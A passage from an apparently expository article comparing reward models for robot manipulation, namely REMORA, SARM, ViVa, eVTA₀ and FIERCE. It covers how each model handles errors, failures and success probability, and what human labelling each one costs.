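Suppose the target for the cup rises by 0.1 per frame and has reached 0.6 when the robot drops the cup. If the marked error lasts three frames, the target falls to 0.3. If it lasts ten, β is 0.06 and the target falls to 0. The target is right to fall in both cases, but the size of the decrease depends on how long the error lasts, not on how much progress the robot lost. A cup that falls all the way to the floor within one marked frame lowers the target by only 0.1.

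Wang and colleagues' ReSTEP dataset has 3,156 recordings of one type of robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. Only 263 contain a mistake, and about 1.3% of all frames are marked as errors. Every recording ends in success, so a model can learn from ReSTEP what a slip and a recovery look like, but not a failure from which the robot never recovers.

REMORA also updates a memory with every new frame, which helps when two stages look alike, such as the two passes of the hand in the earlier drawer example. It predicts a probability for each of 201 progress values and chooses the peak nearest to its previous estimate, which avoids averaging the two stages if the stage is still unclear. On the bottle task, using the median of the distribution instead raised the average error from 0.033 to 0.060.

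The evidence that the memory itself helps is weaker. On the parcel task, a version that saw four images from the last 0.1 seconds had an error of 0.0149. Spreading the four images over three seconds lowered it to 0.0114, and the memory lowered it to 0.0110. Only one of the 196 test recordings contained a mistake, so a model that used its memory to track elapsed time might have improved as well. The published comparison doesn't include a version without memory on the bottle task, where 25 of 120 test recordings had mistakes.

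Wang and colleagues trained SARM on the same error-aware targets and compared the two.

| Model | Parcels, error | Parcels, rank correlation | Bottles, error | Bottles, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMORA | 0.011 | 0.999 | 0.033 | 0.959 |
| SARM | 0.018 | 0.988 | 0.035 | 0.978 |

REMORA is clearly better on parcels and much smoother on both tasks. On bottles, where mistakes are common, its error is only 5% lower, and SARM orders the frames better. These averages cover whole recordings, so the few frames with mistakes hardly affect them. Averaging over only the marked mistakes would test the idea better. Training a policy on the scores would too, but Wang and colleagues leave that to future work.

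### Adding a constant for failure

An outcome label is much cheaper than marking stages and errors, because someone only has to say whether the execution succeeded. *ViVa* builds this label into its training target, which counts the remaining time, so lower is better. For frame t of an execution with T frames, the target is

G_t = (T − t)/T after a success, and G_t = (T − t)/T + 1 after a failure

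The constant separates the two groups completely, since successes have targets below 1 and failures have targets of 1 or more. But it cancels in the change from one frame to the next. After a success the change is

(T − t − 1)/T − (T − t)/T = −1/T

and after a failure it is

[(T − t − 1)/T + 1] − [(T − t)/T + 1] = −1/T

In the ten-frame cup example, the targets around the drop are:

| Frame | Target, smooth success | Target, dropped cup | Change from the previous frame, both |
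|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| 7 (the cup falls) | 0.3 | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

Taken literally, these targets credit every action equally, as plain time labels do. They mark the whole execution as bad without identifying which action made it bad.

A trained network can still learn to penalise the drop, because frame 6 doesn't show how the execution will end. Suppose eight of ten executions that reach this state succeed, and in the other two the robot drops the cup at frame 7. A network that minimises squared error predicts the average at frame 6, which is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.6. After a drop it predicts 1.3, which is worse by 0.7. If the cup stays in the hand, the estimate improves by 0.3.

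Credit for single actions thus comes from comparing executions that pass through similar states but end differently. This credit disappears if the network can recognise the failed executions before anything goes wrong, for instance because the laboratory recorded them on another day in different light. The network then predicts 1.4 before the drop and 1.3 after it, so the drop looks like ordinary progress.

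*ViVa* reports that, at error frames people had marked, its estimate moved in the right direction 100% of the time for shirt folding, 61% for packing a box and 78% for tidying a paper roll. The rates for a VLM-based value model were 50%, 51% and 67%. Both models had learned from about 20 hours of demonstrations for this test, so the result is weak evidence about the constant for failures.

The robot trials did use failures, with two rounds of practice supplying 250 successful and 100 failed executions for each task. Average success rose from 40% for the shared starting policy to 80% with ViVa and 63.3% with the VLM-based model. Both models learned from outcomes, so the difference in success comes from the network rather than the labels.

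### Predicting the chance of success

A model can also avoid using elapsed time entirely. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) trains a model, eVTA₀, to predict the probability p_t that the current execution will end in success. At the last frame, the target is the outcome, 1 for success or 0 for failure. At every earlier frame, the target is a slowly updated copy of the model's prediction for the next frame, so information about the outcome gradually spreads backwards through the video.

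If p_t is correct, it equals the average of the possible values of p_{t+1}. In the example with ten executions, p is 0.8 at frame 6. It then rises to 1 if the robot keeps hold of the cup and falls to 0 if the robot drops it, so the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The drop lowers p by 0.8, while a pause doesn't change p unless time is running out. eVTA₀ receives only five recent moments, so it can't count frames from the start.

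Wu and colleagues train eVTA₀ without demonstrations, although the policy that produced its training data had learned from some. Their targets don't depend only on outcomes, since a failed execution gets a final target above 0 if it resembles successful ones. They make this adjustment because some robots fail only by running out of time. But an empty hand that moves smoothly to the shelf could also resemble a success, so the adjustment may restore some of the reward for the usual motion.

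In one published example, a robot lifts a bowl and then tips it over while placing it on a plate. eVTA₀'s prediction rises when the robot lifts the bowl, falls when the placement becomes unstable and stays low. Robometer's score remains high after the attempt goes wrong. The averages over two sets of simulated tasks are consistent with this example. The reversed columns give the correlation on demonstrations played backwards, where 1 is again the best value.

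| Model | LIBERO, VOC | LIBERO, reversed | LIBERO, tau | MetaWorld, VOC | MetaWorld, reversed | MetaWorld, tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAC, larger version, fine-tuned | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| eVTA₀ | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.94 |

On LIBERO, Robometer's predictions follow the frame order of successful videos more closely, while eVTA₀ is better at telling successes from failures. The training data favoured eVTA₀. For each set of tasks, eVTA₀ learned from 1,600 executions by the same kind of policy that produced the test executions. Robometer was fine-tuned on 400 demonstrations and 452 failures that Wu and colleagues made by randomly disturbing demonstrated actions. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of predicting success from the benefit of learning from a policy's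 own mistakes.

Training policies on eVTA₀'s scores raised their success on all four groups of LIBERO tasks, by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points. On the group with the longest tasks, it raised success by 10.8 points, while training on the success signal alone lowered it by 1.4 points and training on Robometer lowered it by 13.8. When Nie and colleagues tested Robometer against Event2Reward, it did slightly better than the success signal on LIBERO, so the large loss probably depends on how the training used Robometer's score.

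### A score that depends on the policy

The chance of success depends on the policy, so it changes as the policy improves. A clumsy policy has a 0.2 chance of success from the rim grip in the earlier example, but a more careful one may have a 0.9 chance. A reward model trained on the clumsy policy's executions would then undervalue the grip. Task progress doesn't have this problem, because a cup at shelf height is equally far along whichever policy is controlling the robot.

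Wu and colleagues retrain the reward model on new executions as the policy improves. On real robots, this raised success by 20 to 26 points over the initial policy. Success was also 8 to 12 points higher than with a fixed reward model, although the fixed model had learned from the same accumulated executions.

*FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) rewards progress and subtracts a penalty for the predicted risk of failure, because an action can look like progress while making failure more likely. For example, pushing a misaligned connector towards its socket looks like progress but may jam the connector.

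On two real tasks, putting a peg in a hole and stacking cups, policies averaged 92% success with this reward. The average was 86% when the model stopped learning from new executions during practice, 85% without the risk penalty, and 83% with Robometer's score. Each condition had one training run, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

To narrow down which action caused a failure, Tan and colleagues also reset a simulator to the same state several times, try different actions and compare how often each leads to success. This tests an action directly, but a real scene is hard to restore exactly. Leaving out these comparisons lowered the success rate by only two or three points.

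### What the labels cost and what they miss

Outcome labels need the least human work. SARM's annotators divided 700 shirt-folding videos into stages, and each new task needs its own stages and annotations. Wang and colleagues name this dependence on task-specific labels as a limitation of REMORA. Labeling a new task for Event2Reward takes about a minute, but it requires recordings of failed attempts at that task.

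Outcome labels require less work from annotators but more from the robot, because a model needs many executions to learn which states lead to failure. Collecting a hundred failed attempts per task, as in *ViVa*, is practical with shirts and cardboard boxes, but not with glassware or near people. Reinforcement learning supplies failures without extra data collection, because a robot fails during training anyway. But those failures come only after practice has begun, so the first reward model has to be trained without failures or with ones from a simulator or another robot.

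Failures from other tasks help to some extent. Zhao and colleagues trained one reward model on simulated executions of ten tasks and another on the same number of executions spread over fifty. Across all fifty tasks, the average progress error was 0.176 for the ten-task model and 0.126 for the fifty-task model. On the ten tasks included in both training sets, the fifty-task model was slightly worse, with an error of 0.139 against 0.120. A laboratory with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between covering more tasks and covering its own task well.

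No collection contains every failure. The failures in RoboFailAtlas come from one kind of policy, and a policy in training may fail in new ways, particularly where the reward model's score is too high. Retraining the reward model on new executions corrects its score only after the robot has failed, and only if someone or something labels the execution as a failure. If the reward model itself produces the labels, an execution that ends with an empty hand over the shelf can enter the new training data as a success.

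Another proposal is to have the reward model estimate its uncertainty and give less reward in unfamiliar states. Tian and colleagues reply that a model trained only on successes has no data showing how often it mistakes a failure for a success. Even a small set of real failures would let a laboratory measure that rate, at least for the kinds of failure in the set.
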